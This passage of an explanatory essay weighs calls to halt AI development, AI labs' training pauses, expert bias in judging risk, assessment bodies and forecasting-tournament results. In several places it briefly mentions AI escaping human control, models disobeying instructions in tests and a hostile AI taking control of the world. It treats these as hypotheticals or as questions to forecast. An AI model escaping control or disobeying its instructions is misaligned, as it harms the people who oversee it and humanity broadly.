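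Anthropic followed on 30 November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that the company had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the longest and most expensive stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a huge body of data. According to UA.News, the delay is at least six weeks, and Amodei said no safety incident had caused it. Dozens of engineers had already moved from making models more capable to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller experiments continued, which would make up some of the lost time, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

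The 2023 letter called for a public, verifiable pause that included all key actors. Anthropic's delay is public, but outsiders cannot verify most of it, and no one else has to follow. Anthropic also decides for itself when the work is good enough to resume. OpenAI's pause has the same weaknesses.

If safety research took the thirty years that Yudkowsky suggested, a halt would also have to last about 260 times as long as Anthropic's six weeks. If every American company stopped for six weeks, they would use up about a quarter of the six-month lead over China that Scher and colleagues describe. They can stop for that long without losing the lead, so their willingness to do so is weak evidence that they would accept a halt long enough to lose it.

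Their motives may also be mixed. According to UA.News, critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accuse Anthropic of using fear to get rules that will hold back its competitors. The Semafor editor Reed Albergotti points out that slower development also helps the labs financially, because each new model costs far more than the last. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, but good news from a broker and a stock index arrived the same day, so it is unclear whether investors were welcoming the delay. A pause that benefits a company financially may still be sincere, but it shows little about what the company would do when safety is expensive.

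Amodei does not think voluntary pauses are enough, and wants Congress to make the rules binding. Under his proposal, regulators could block the release of dangerous models, and companies could not train or use models above a certain level of ability without adequate safeguards. He also wants companies to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which he compares to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor. The wait would only slow development, so it would not satisfy Yudkowsky or anyone else who thinks advanced AI would be fatal however slowly it is developed.

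OpenAI responded within hours. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed a ceiling on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improved. To measure this, they suggested a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that laboratories calculate the score differently, so their results are hard to compare. Altman and Brockman did not say what role the government would play or what would happen to a company that exceeded the ceiling. Two of the leading developers agree that there should be a limit, but they still have no shared way to measure it three and a half years after Hinton said the remedy for AI risk was unclear.

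The pauses show that stopping a frontier training run is technically easy, and that a large company can do it without collapsing. Nobody could run a similar experiment with a country's oil supply. But the pauses have not tested the difficult parts of a binding halt, which are keeping rivals in it for years, catching secret projects and deciding when to start again. Even a short joint pause may require a change in the law, because competitors who agree to slow down together could be violating antitrust rules. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

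## Why experts might overstate or understate danger in their own field

Every demand to stop AI development relies on an estimate of the danger, and most of those estimates come from people who work on AI. Critics say that specialists in many fields think the world should pay more attention to their own subject, whether that is volcanic eruptions, pandemics, climate change or AI. If specialists generally exaggerate, the public should discount what they say about both climate change and AI.

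The criticism has some logic. If specialists in ten fields each rank their own field's danger as the greatest facing humanity, at least nine of the groups are wrong. But all ten could be right that their danger is larger than outsiders think, since outsiders spend little time on any of them.

The own-field effect is how much higher specialists rate the danger in their own field than comparable specialists in other fields rate it. The effect alone doesn't show which group is mistaken, because that depends on what causes the difference.

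### Who enters the field

One possible cause is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because people who already hold a view are likelier to enter a group or answer a survey. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 computer scientists put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1%, and the other 100 put it at 20%. The worried ones are much more likely to make the risk their career. If 2% of the relaxed scientists and 50% of the worried ones become risk specialists, the new field has

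900 × 0.02 = 18 relaxed members and 100 × 0.50 = 50 worried members.

So 50 of the 68 specialists, or about 74%, put the risk at 20%, compared with a tenth of the original 1,000 scientists, though nobody has learned anything new. The average estimate is 2.9% among all 1,000 scientists and 15% among the specialists. A journalist who interviews only specialists will report that the field broadly agrees, but that agreement is no better evidence of danger than the original split of 900 to 100.

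The scientists who stay out of the field are also a selected group, because half of the worried ones have entered it, reducing the worried share of those outside from 10% to about 5%. This distortion is smaller than the one among specialists, but outsiders aren't perfectly neutral either.

Selection can also make a field too relaxed. People who think nuclear power is dangerous seldom become nuclear engineers, and people who think advanced AI could kill everyone may refuse to build it. So AI safety researchers could be more worried than computer scientists in general, and AI developers less worried, even if neither group has better evidence.

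The same thing can happen when researchers answer surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined to take part in a large survey of AI researchers because he thought many questions took the "AI-doomer" perspective. If many sceptics declined for this reason, the respondents would be more worried than the field as a whole. But people also ignore surveys for reasons unrelated to their views. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, did not take part because she generally doesn't answer e-mails from strangers who want her to do more work.

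### Attention, money and publicity

Other causes would change people's minds after they enter a field. People tend to think an event is more likely when they can easily imagine it, and someone who spends every working day imagining how AI could escape human control will find it easy to imagine. Specialists may also know the dangers in their own field better than the safeguards outside it. An AI researcher might know exactly how a model could help someone design a virus, but very little about how health officials contain an outbreak.

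Critics of climate science more often blame money. *Climate change prediction* (2013), by Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, describes a common accusation that climate scientists exaggerate to win research funding and media attention. Critics often quote the climatologist Stephen Schneider, who said that scientists have to "offer up scary scenarios" and make little mention of their doubts. They usually leave out the rest of the passage, where he described a conflict between being effective and being honest and said he hoped scientists would be both. He was worried about exaggeration in short media interviews, so the quotation is poor evidence that scientists exaggerate in their research.

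AI researchers face the same accusation. Critics of the survey that Dietterich declined told Scientific American that its organiser, AI Impacts, had received money from funders who promote concern about existential risk. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that she had also written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct. Her reply is relevant to her own fairness, but it doesn't show whether the funders would have paid for a survey they expected to be reassuring.

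Safety researchers often answer that they could earn more by building AI than by warning about it. This is probably true for many of them, and it makes greed an unlikely reason for entering the field. It is a weaker answer to the charge about status. A researcher who has spent ten years warning about a danger would be embarrassed to conclude that it is small, and might also lose his job.

AI companies have a different reason to exaggerate. A company that calls its next model dangerous also tells customers and investors that the model is powerful. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, told Scientific American that people use vague talk of extinction as a "smokescreen" to distract from more urgent harms AI already causes.

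The desire for publicity explains fewer warnings than critics sometimes suggest. It might account for what AI executives say, but not for warnings from Russell, who works at a university, or from Hinton, who left Google before he gave his. It also explains warnings that require no sacrifice better than those that do. A company that wanted only publicity would have little reason to delay a model, although a short delay might be worthwhile.

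### Scientific reticence

There is also evidence that scientists understate danger. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, Hansen (2007) recalls saying that the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. A lawyer for car makers, questioning him in a case against California's air regulator, told him to name a glaciologist who publicly agreed. He couldn't, although ice sheet experts had expressed deep concern to him in conversation and by e-mail. He attributes this to "scientific reticence", a reluctance to state alarming conclusions in public.

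Hansen thinks money partly explains this reluctance. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned that global warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise sea levels by several metres. Hansen noticed that people saw the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative, and he believed that those who played down the danger were also more successful at getting funding. After Hansen published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his research and criticised the paper at a workshop.

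If Hansen is right, alarm may bring money to a field while the scientist who raises it loses funding. A climate scientist who wants a grant would do best to let somebody else give the warning. But Hansen is describing his own lost grant, and he concedes that he couldn't prove that scientists were being reticent about the ice sheets.

Better evidence comes from a conference in Massachusetts in the late 1980s, held after Hansen had told Congress that human-caused warming was under way. The reporter Richard Kerr covered a dispute between Hansen and his colleagues. Participants told Kerr that most of them would say in a secret ballot that greenhouse warming was probably there, but they were bothered that Hansen was telling Congress things "we are reluctant to say ourselves". At that meeting, scientists' public statements were milder than their private beliefs.

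Brysse and colleagues argue that scientists commonly demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one, a habit they call "erring on the side of least drama". The IPCC's 2001 report, for example, projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Summer sea ice in the Arctic also shrank faster than the models had simulated.

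They also interviewed scientists who had worked on the ozone layer and the Antarctic ice. In one of their cases, NASA warned in February 1992 that a major ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring, because its scientists had measured high levels of the chlorine compound that destroys ozone. The rest of the winter was warmer than expected, and no hole formed. The Washington Times accused NASA of crying wolf, and an agency spokesman said it would put out no further press release until it had "a complete story to tell". In 2011 the Arctic did have an ozone hole, comparable to some of those over Antarctica. The 1992 warning was reasonable even though no hole appeared, because it said only that one could form, but the attacks taught NASA to wait longer next time.

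The IPCC's 2007 report is another example. New observations showed that parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than the models indicated. The authors considered publishing several rough estimates, or presenting their figure as a probable minimum. Instead, they left out any future acceleration of the ice flow, because they thought they understood it too poorly, and gave a range of 18 to 59 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2100. Individual scientists soon published estimates as high as 2 metres. Several of the IPCC authors said in interviews that they had made the best judgement possible at the time, which may be true. But many readers took the range as a prediction of the total rise, so leaving out the most worrying part made the future look safer.

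Political attacks can't be the whole explanation, because scientists behaved similarly when they argued about what killed the dinosaurs. In the 1980s many geologists resisted the idea that it was a giant meteorite, even though no industry stood to lose money and no government had to act. Geologists had been taught to explain the past by slow, familiar processes, and a sudden catastrophe seemed unscientific to some of them. Brysse and colleagues conclude that scientists are reluctant to be dramatic even when nobody threatens them.

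They chose their own cases, though, so they cannot show how common the habit is. They also note that the first IPCC report projected too much warming and too much sea-level rise. The temperature projections that Hausfather and colleagues checked weren't biased towards caution either, since slightly more of them were too warm than too cool. Alexis Berg, a climate researcher at Harvard, rejected a claim that his field had badly underestimated warming. He said in Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence* that climate scientists had made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s.

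The evidence for reticence among climate scientists is strongest for ice sheets, which they could not yet model well, and weakest for global temperature. This matters for AI because researchers understand loss of control over AI even less well than geologists understood ice sheets in 2007.

### Why AI researchers might play the danger down

Human extinction is a far more dramatic conclusion than a metre of sea-level rise, and most people know the idea of murderous machines from films. An AI researcher who warns about human extinction may therefore look foolish to the colleagues who review his papers and decide on his promotion.

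A researcher may also think that silence is the cautious choice. But while a cautious scientist waits for strong evidence before announcing that a dam could burst, a cautious engineer builds the dam to survive a bigger flood than anyone has recorded. AI researchers do both kinds of work, and the scientific habit of waiting for strong evidence could make them careless when they build systems.

Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for companies that sell it, and they often own shares that would lose value if development halted for a long time. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. If someone who had signed stayed silent, the public could not tell whether they had nothing alarming to say or were keeping to the agreement. OpenAI dropped the practice after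 reporters revealed it.

AI researchers also have a personal reason to reject the warnings. Researchers who conclude that advanced AI could kill everyone may have to accept that their life's work contributed to the danger, and most people would look hard for a flaw in the argument for that conclusion. Hinton accepted it at 75, when he had much less to lose than a researcher of 30.

All these stories about motives are weak because anyone can invent one to explain why an expert would overstate a danger or understate it. When an AI company warns about its product, critics call the warning an advertisement, but they could have accused the company of protecting its profits if it had said the product was safe. Critics can also say that a safety researcher gives a high estimate to keep his job, or a low one to please respectable colleagues. People can tell the same stories about experts on climate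 change or nuclear war. If a critic would have a motive ready whatever an expert said, the motive is no reason to think the expert's claim is false.

A statement deserves extra trust when it clearly goes against the speaker's interests. For example, a tobacco company's scientist who reports that cigarettes cause cancer is more credible because her employer has an interest in her saying the opposite. AI executives have reasons both to alarm the public and to reassure it, so it is hard to know how much extra trust their warnings deserve.

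### What assessment bodies can correct

Governments can reduce their dependence on individual scientists by asking a large group to assess the evidence together. The best-known such group is the IPCC, which selected 743 experts from about 2,827 nominations for its sixth assessment (IPCC, 2024). It looks for experts with a range of scientific views and from a mix of countries, and applies a conflict-of-interest policy.

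Outside experts then review the drafts. They have been able to register by declaring their own expertise, so a sceptic can take part as easily as an activist. According to the IPCC, reviewers and governments sent in 206,478 comments on the sixth assessment, or about 278 for each of the 743 experts. The authors must answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing, and the IPCC publishes the comments and answers. An author who exaggerates the importance of his subject therefore has to defend the claim publicly to other people who know the subject.

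IPCC authors also have to use fixed terms for how sure they are. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%. Authors can also state their confidence in a finding on a five-step scale, based on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) tells authors to describe how they reached each judgement, so that readers can trace it back to the evidence.

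Under these rules, a report would probably not give a number such as a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to say when evidence is limited and agreement is low, and in those cases to give neither a probability nor a level of confidence. But they also ask for information about unlikely outcomes with very large consequences, in words if numbers are impossible. An AI report that followed the rules would therefore have to discuss extinction and admit that nobody can reliably estimate its probability.

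Governments must agree on every line of the IPCC's summaries for policymakers, with the authors present to keep the wording consistent with the science. They accept the much longer chapters as a whole rather than line by line, the IPCC explains. *Governmental approval*, a scholarly chapter based partly on visits to IPCC sessions between 2014 and 2022, describes how the scientific discussion turns into diplomacy when a sentence touches on the international climate negotiations. *Politics of approval* calls the approval session governments' last opportunity to "contain, control or elevate" what the findings mean.

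When governments approve a summary line by line, they can remove exaggeration, but those that export oil also have reason to remove accurate statements. The summary is therefore most useful as a minimum estimate of the danger. Any alarming sentence in it is hard to dismiss as activism, because the oil exporters agreed to it.

The nearest equivalent for AI is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel. The countries listed include China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers had "full discretion" over the content, so governments did not approve the text line by line. This protects the writers from pressure from diplomats, but it also lets a government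 that dislikes a finding say it never agreed to it.

The writers could also draw on people who do not share Bengio's views. The senior advisers include Hinton and Russell, but also Dietterich and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his doubts about extreme forecasts. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers. Bengio and colleagues say the writing team considers reviewers' feedback and includes it "where appropriate", which is a weaker requirement than answering every comment in writing.

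Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the report and has publicly warned about extinction. This doesn't make the report wrong, but critics will bring it up. He also co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI with the journalist Maria Ressa. The United Nations says the panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and are independent of governments and companies. If the panel and the report agree, their agreement will still count for less than if different people led them.

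Both the IPCC and the AI report can catch an individual's mistakes, such as a neglected study or an overconfident claim, but they are much worse at correcting a bias that most of their contributors share. If an assessment body took all its authors from the 68 specialists in the invented example, their average estimate would be close to 15%. Adding more authors from the same field would make the average more stable but would not bring it down to the 2.9% average of the original thousand.

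Group work may make a shared bias worse. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become too sure of it, and they suggest that authors write down their own estimates before any discussion. Brysse and colleagues suspect that scientists avoid dramatic claims more in groups than alone. Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse's team that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than those the IPCC had published.

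The IPCC does not compare climate change with AI, and Bengio and colleagues deliberately limited their report to risks from the most advanced AI systems, so neither group can say whether specialists overrate the danger in their own field compared with others.

### What a charge of bias can prove

A reader who learns that a specialist is biased should give her testimony less weight. To use invented numbers, suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is dangerous. An unbiased specialist would warn him 80% of the time if the system is dangerous and 20% of the time if it is safe, so her warning should raise his estimate to about 31%. A biased specialist might warn him 95% of the time if the system is dangerous and 80% of the time if it is safe, so her warning should raise his estimate to only about 12%.

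So even a severe bias only returns the reader to roughly his original estimate. It gives him no reason to go below 10%, because a worthless warning is not evidence of safety. People who dismiss AI risk because the experts have an interest in it often show that a warning deserves little trust and then conclude, without the separate evidence they would need, that the danger is small.

An accusation of bias also doesn't weaken arguments and measurements that other people can check. A thermometer gives the same reading whatever its owner thinks of the oil industry. If an AI researcher publishes an experiment in which a model disobeyed its instructions, a sceptic can repeat it. Bias can still affect which results reach the public. If twenty teams look for disobedient models and only the three that find one publish their results, each paper may be accurate, but together they can make disobedience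 look much more common than it is.

Warnings about AI depend more on experts' judgement than warnings about the climate do, so an accusation of bias weakens them more. But a reader who distrusts the AI experts can still examine their arguments step by step and consider the results of tests on existing systems.

Specialists may also be more worried because they know more. NASA's engineers rated the space shuttle far riskier than their managers did, and the engineers' estimate was much closer to the truth, even though someone could have attributed it to an own-field effect because they spent their days thinking about how shuttles fail. But knowledge doesn't always increase alarm. Nuclear engineers are generally less worried about nuclear power than the public is.

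### Telling bias from knowledge

A single survey can't show whether specialists are biased or well informed. Suppose now that all 1,000 computer scientists start by putting the risk at 1%, that 68 of them become specialists by chance, and that 50 of those raise their estimate to 20% after studying good evidence. A survey would find that 74% of specialists say 20%, the same result as in the earlier example, where nobody had learned anything.

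Researchers would have to follow people over time to tell the two cases apart. They could ask doctoral students to estimate several dangers when they start and again five years later, including those who have since changed subject or left research.

| Explanation | What researchers would find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Selection | Specialists already gave high estimates before they entered, and changed them little afterwards |
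| Constant attention | Estimates rise after people enter a field and fall after they leave it, even in fields where the danger is known to be small |
| Funding and status | Estimates are higher among people whose income depends on the danger, and fall when they retire or get secure jobs |
| Company publicity | Executives warn more before product launches and fundraising, and are calmer in internal documents |
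| Reticence | People give higher estimates anonymously than under their own names |
| Knowledge | Estimates change after new evidence, and specialists make better forecasts than outsiders on questions with known answers |

More than one of these explanations could be true at once, and some are hard to tell apart. Attention and knowledge, for example, would both make people more worried after they enter a field. To separate the two better, researchers could pay a randomly chosen half of a group of sceptics to study AI risk for several months, and the other half to study an equally frightening danger that experts know to be remote. If attention alone causes worry, both halves should become more worried about the danger they studied. If evidence causes it, only those who studied a real danger should stay worried after also reading the best counterarguments.

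The most convincing test would compare specialists with outsiders on short-term forecasts, such as how often AI systems will disobey instructions in tests next year. If the specialists are clearly more accurate, their greater worry deserves some extra weight.

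## What surveys and forecasting tournaments show about experts

To measure how much experts overrate the risks from their own field, researchers need AI specialists and climate specialists to rate both AI and climate change. Critics who say that experts overrate their own field often point out that AI researchers worry about AI more than other people do. This comparison can mislead, because some people are more pessimistic than others about everything. A person who expects governments to fail in a crisis, for example, will give high odds to nuclear war, pandemics and AI alike.

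### Cancelling out general pessimism

Suppose that AI specialists and nuclear specialists each estimate the chance of human extinction this century from AI and from nuclear war, with these invented results:

| | Extinction from AI | Extinction from nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| AI specialists | 6% | 1% |
| Nuclear specialists | 1% | 1.5% |

The AI specialists rate AI six times as high as the nuclear specialists do, which looks like a huge own-field effect. But the nuclear specialists rate nuclear war only 1.5 times as high as the AI specialists do. Both results would follow if the AI specialists were twice as pessimistic about everything, and each group also tripled the danger in its own field. When the subject is AI, the two effects add to each other, and 3 × 2 = 6. When it is nuclear war, they work against each other, and 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5. Multiplying the two ratios removes the pessimism:

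6 × 1.5 = 9, and √9 = 3.

The own-field effect is therefore a factor of three on average, half the estimate from the AI column alone. The method can't show how the effect divides between the two fields. If AI specialists overstated the risk from AI ninefold and nuclear specialists didn't overstate the risk from nuclear weapons at all, the average would still be three.

### The 2022 tournament

The best data so far come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict events, ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters, who had proven records on questions up to about two years ahead, and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 worked on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons, 9 on climate change and 15 on long-run risks to humanity in general.

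Participants first made forecasts alone and then discussed them in teams. Later, superforecasters and experts argued with each other. The organisers paid for accurate forecasts on questions that would soon have answers, and for written arguments that helped others forecast better.

Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers scored forecasts of distant events with a method called reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave an estimate and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. If the experts' median turned out to be 3%, someone who had predicted 4% scored better than someone who had predicted 15%. The method assumes that people who understand others' views well also tend to judge the evidence well. Some evidence supports it on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether it works for forecasts about 2100.

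Participants who scored best on this measure gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. This favours the lower estimates only slightly, because superforecasters outscored experts by being better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group and have spent years discussing forecasts with each other.

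### What the participants predicted

The organisers counted an event as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive, and as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. The two questions did not cover every existential risk. If an AI system permanently took control of the world but left nearly everyone alive, that would count as neither.

| Event by 2100 | Specialists' median | Superforecasters' median | Ratio |
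|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Catastrophe from nuclear war | 8% | 4% | 2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |

People sometimes quote the 6% and 1% figures for extinction from any cause as the figures for AI. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, made this mistake in an interview published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

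The specialists' estimates of extinction risk were about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war, so by this measure the superforecasters were about as sceptical of the nuclear specialists as of the AI specialists. The two fields differed more on the catastrophe questions, where the ratio for AI was nearly three times the ratio for nuclear war.

A blogger who worked from the tournament's raw data reported a median of 3% for the nuclear specialists, which would raise the nuclear ratio to about 40. The Forecasting Research Institute gives 0.55% in both its results table and its comparison with earlier estimates, so 0.55% is the safer figure. The blogger may have mixed up two figures, since 3% is also what the AI specialists gave for AI.

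Forecasters on the nuclear questions disagreed most about nuclear winter, the theory that soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests worldwide. Some doubted that even a global nuclear war would cause one. One team noted that much of the research comes from people who have campaigned for arms control, but couldn't tell whether the campaigning had led to the frightening results or was a response to them. Sceptics face the same problem when they judge researchers who warn about AI.

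Many forecasters thought it would be too difficult for an AI to kill almost everyone. People live in deserts, on remote islands and in isolated tribes, and even a hostile AI might have no reason to hunt them down. These are much stronger reasons to expect survivors than to expect that people would stay in control.

The two groups still disagreed when both assumed that advanced AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 then rose to 1%, and the AI specialists' rose to 6%.

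Superforecasters still wanted to spend money on AI risk. When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 extra researchers, among several global risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The main exception was a question about dividing $50 billion in an imaginary world that had spent nothing on any of these risks, where superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second in the final survey. So someone can accept the superforecasters' probability and still think that AI risk needs more research, though whether the probability is 3% or 0.38% matters more when deciding on a costly halt.

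### What the nuclear questions show about own-field bias

The nuclear questions allow a better comparison for measuring the effect of judging one's own field, because experts on AI, biology and climate also answered them. The ratios between specialists and superforecasters do not measure this effect, because the two groups differ in other ways.

| Group | Extinction from nuclear war by 2100 | Catastrophe from nuclear war by 2100 |
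|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists | 0.55% | 8% |
| Experts in other fields | 0.19% | 8% |
| General existential-risk experts | 0.7% | 7.24% |
| Superforecasters | 0.074% | 4% |

Nuclear specialists thought extinction from nuclear war was about three times as likely as experts in other fields did, but both groups gave the same median probability of a nuclear catastrophe. General existential-risk experts gave extinction from nuclear war a slightly higher probability than the nuclear specialists did. Extinction is the generalists' own field, so a tendency to rate risks in one's own field higher may affect their estimates for every cause of extinction.

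The sevenfold gap between nuclear specialists and superforecasters on extinction can be split into two parts:

0.55 ÷ 0.19 = 2.9, and 0.19 ÷ 0.074 = 2.6.

The first part separates nuclear specialists from other experts, and the second separates those other experts from superforecasters. Roughly half of the gap, in this multiplicative sense, would therefore remain if the nuclear specialists had shown no own-field effect. The usual criticism of experts does not explain this remainder, because experts in AI, biology and climate did not make their own fields look more important by rating nuclear war higher than superforecasters did.

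General pessimism probably partly explains why some participants gave high estimates for AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological risks and nuclear weapons. Karger thinks such people may see the world as more fragile, or expect governments to respond badly to a crisis.

The nuclear figures fill only one column of the two-by-two test. A complete test also needs the nuclear specialists' estimates for AI, but the institute's short summary of its AI results compares AI specialists only with superforecasters. The true own-field effect is smaller than threefold if the nuclear specialists were gloomier in general than the other experts, and larger if they were more cheerful. There were also only 13 nuclear specialists, so their median is one person's answer.

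Still, the result gives a rough idea of how much a suspicious reader might discount the AI specialists' estimate. If they had the same own-field effect as the nuclear specialists, and all of it was bias, correcting for it would lower their estimate from 3% to about 1%. A 1% chance of extinction by 2100 is far above the risk Price would accept from an aeroplane, but well below the numbers many campaigners use.

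### Who the experts were

About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in the movement think that AI is one of the greatest dangers facing humanity, and some joined for that reason. Part of the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts may therefore reflect their different ties to the movement.

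According to a reader's comment on the institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The reader suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, since few academics would spend months debating the end of the world with strangers. That is reasonable, but nobody has tested it. Experts might equally have left because they were busy, while superforecasters enter tournaments as a hobby.

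Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and is more worried about AI than most, doubted that the AI experts knew much about AI, writing that he had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes his account at length and treats it as a reason to trust the results less. But McCluskey met only a small fraction of the 169 participants, and the institute says that its sample included well-published researchers from leading laboratories. Other participants complained of careless answers, such as a higher probability for an event by 2030 than by 2050.

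The organisers may have influenced the answers by accident. Their briefing on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of them exactly 5%. One participant, who put extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others had avoided going above Ord's 10%. The superforecasters read the same briefing and still gave a median of 0.38%, so it didn't determine everyone's answer. But experts could have been swayed more by the estimates, particularly if they already respected the people who made them.

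The tournament does not allow a comparison between the own-field effect in climate science and that in AI. It included only nine climate experts, and the organisers asked about future temperatures and clean technology but not about how likely climate change was to cause extinction.

All the forecasts predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a month after the tournament ended. According to Astral Codex Ten, the institute contacted a few participants again in May 2023, and most had not changed their minds.

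### Why so few people changed their minds

The organisers had hoped that months of argument would bring the two sides together, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side moved the other much. They find this puzzling if participants were calmly weighing all the evidence. It is less puzzling if participants looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, and felt freer to do so when no result would embarrass them for decades.

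Two of their findings fit this explanation. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other people were about AI in the long run. Someone who spends most of her time with worried colleagues could easily make this mistake, and her own estimate would then seem more ordinary to her than it is.

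McCluskey blames the format. The organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 of the tournament's 59 questions, which left little time for the ones he thought decisive, such as when AI would become dangerous. He also found that many superforecasters dismissed recent progress as hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

The institute tested whether a better discussion would help. It brought together 22 people, half inclined to worry about AI and half inclined to doubt the danger, who each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The worried group initially put the risk by 2100 at around 25%, and the sceptics put it at around 0.1%. Both groups looked for questions about events before 2030 that would settle the argument. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that even the best of these questions could be expected to close only about one percentage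 point of the gap.

The two groups agreed about more than those two numbers suggest. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically important thinking by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* also gives their estimates for the next thousand years. The sceptics' median was a 30% chance, and the worried group's 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity through a major fall in population, widespread misery or extinction.

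Many of the sceptics therefore thought that AI would be dangerous eventually, but not soon, so their 0.1% is much less reassuring as a long-term forecast. Their view does support taking more time over safety research, and it weakens the claim that governments must halt development this year.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, counting different dates for the same event as separate questions. These answers make it possible to compare specialists and outsiders on short-term forecasts, which is a version of the test that would best separate knowledge from bias. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* finds that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and that both did far better than a sample of educated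 members of the public.

The specialists did better on AI, although both groups underestimated its progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the results AI systems later achieved. The first three rows are standard tests of competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, and understanding of long texts.

| Achievement | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
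| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On average, the specialists gave these outcomes about 2.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Someone who had trusted both groups equally about the pace of AI should now favour the specialists by roughly 2.5 to 1 if the four results count as a single surprise, or by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios, if they count as independent surprises. The lower figure is nearer the truth, because the same general progress in language models drove all four results.

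Climate technology, by contrast, progressed more slowly than both groups had forecast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the specialists' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and specialists 600,000.

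In both fields, specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did. The specialists were more accurate about AI, which advanced quickly, but less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture, which did not. Working in a field seems to have affected forecasts of its progress rather than its danger. Specialists may tend to believe that their own technology will soon advance quickly, but six forecasts are too few to establish this, and the tournament had few climate experts.

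The record is also a reason to give the superforecasters less authority than their name suggests. Individually, neither they nor the experts did better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Those assumptions suited many of the questions, which concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate, so a group's median deserves more trust than any one member's opinion.

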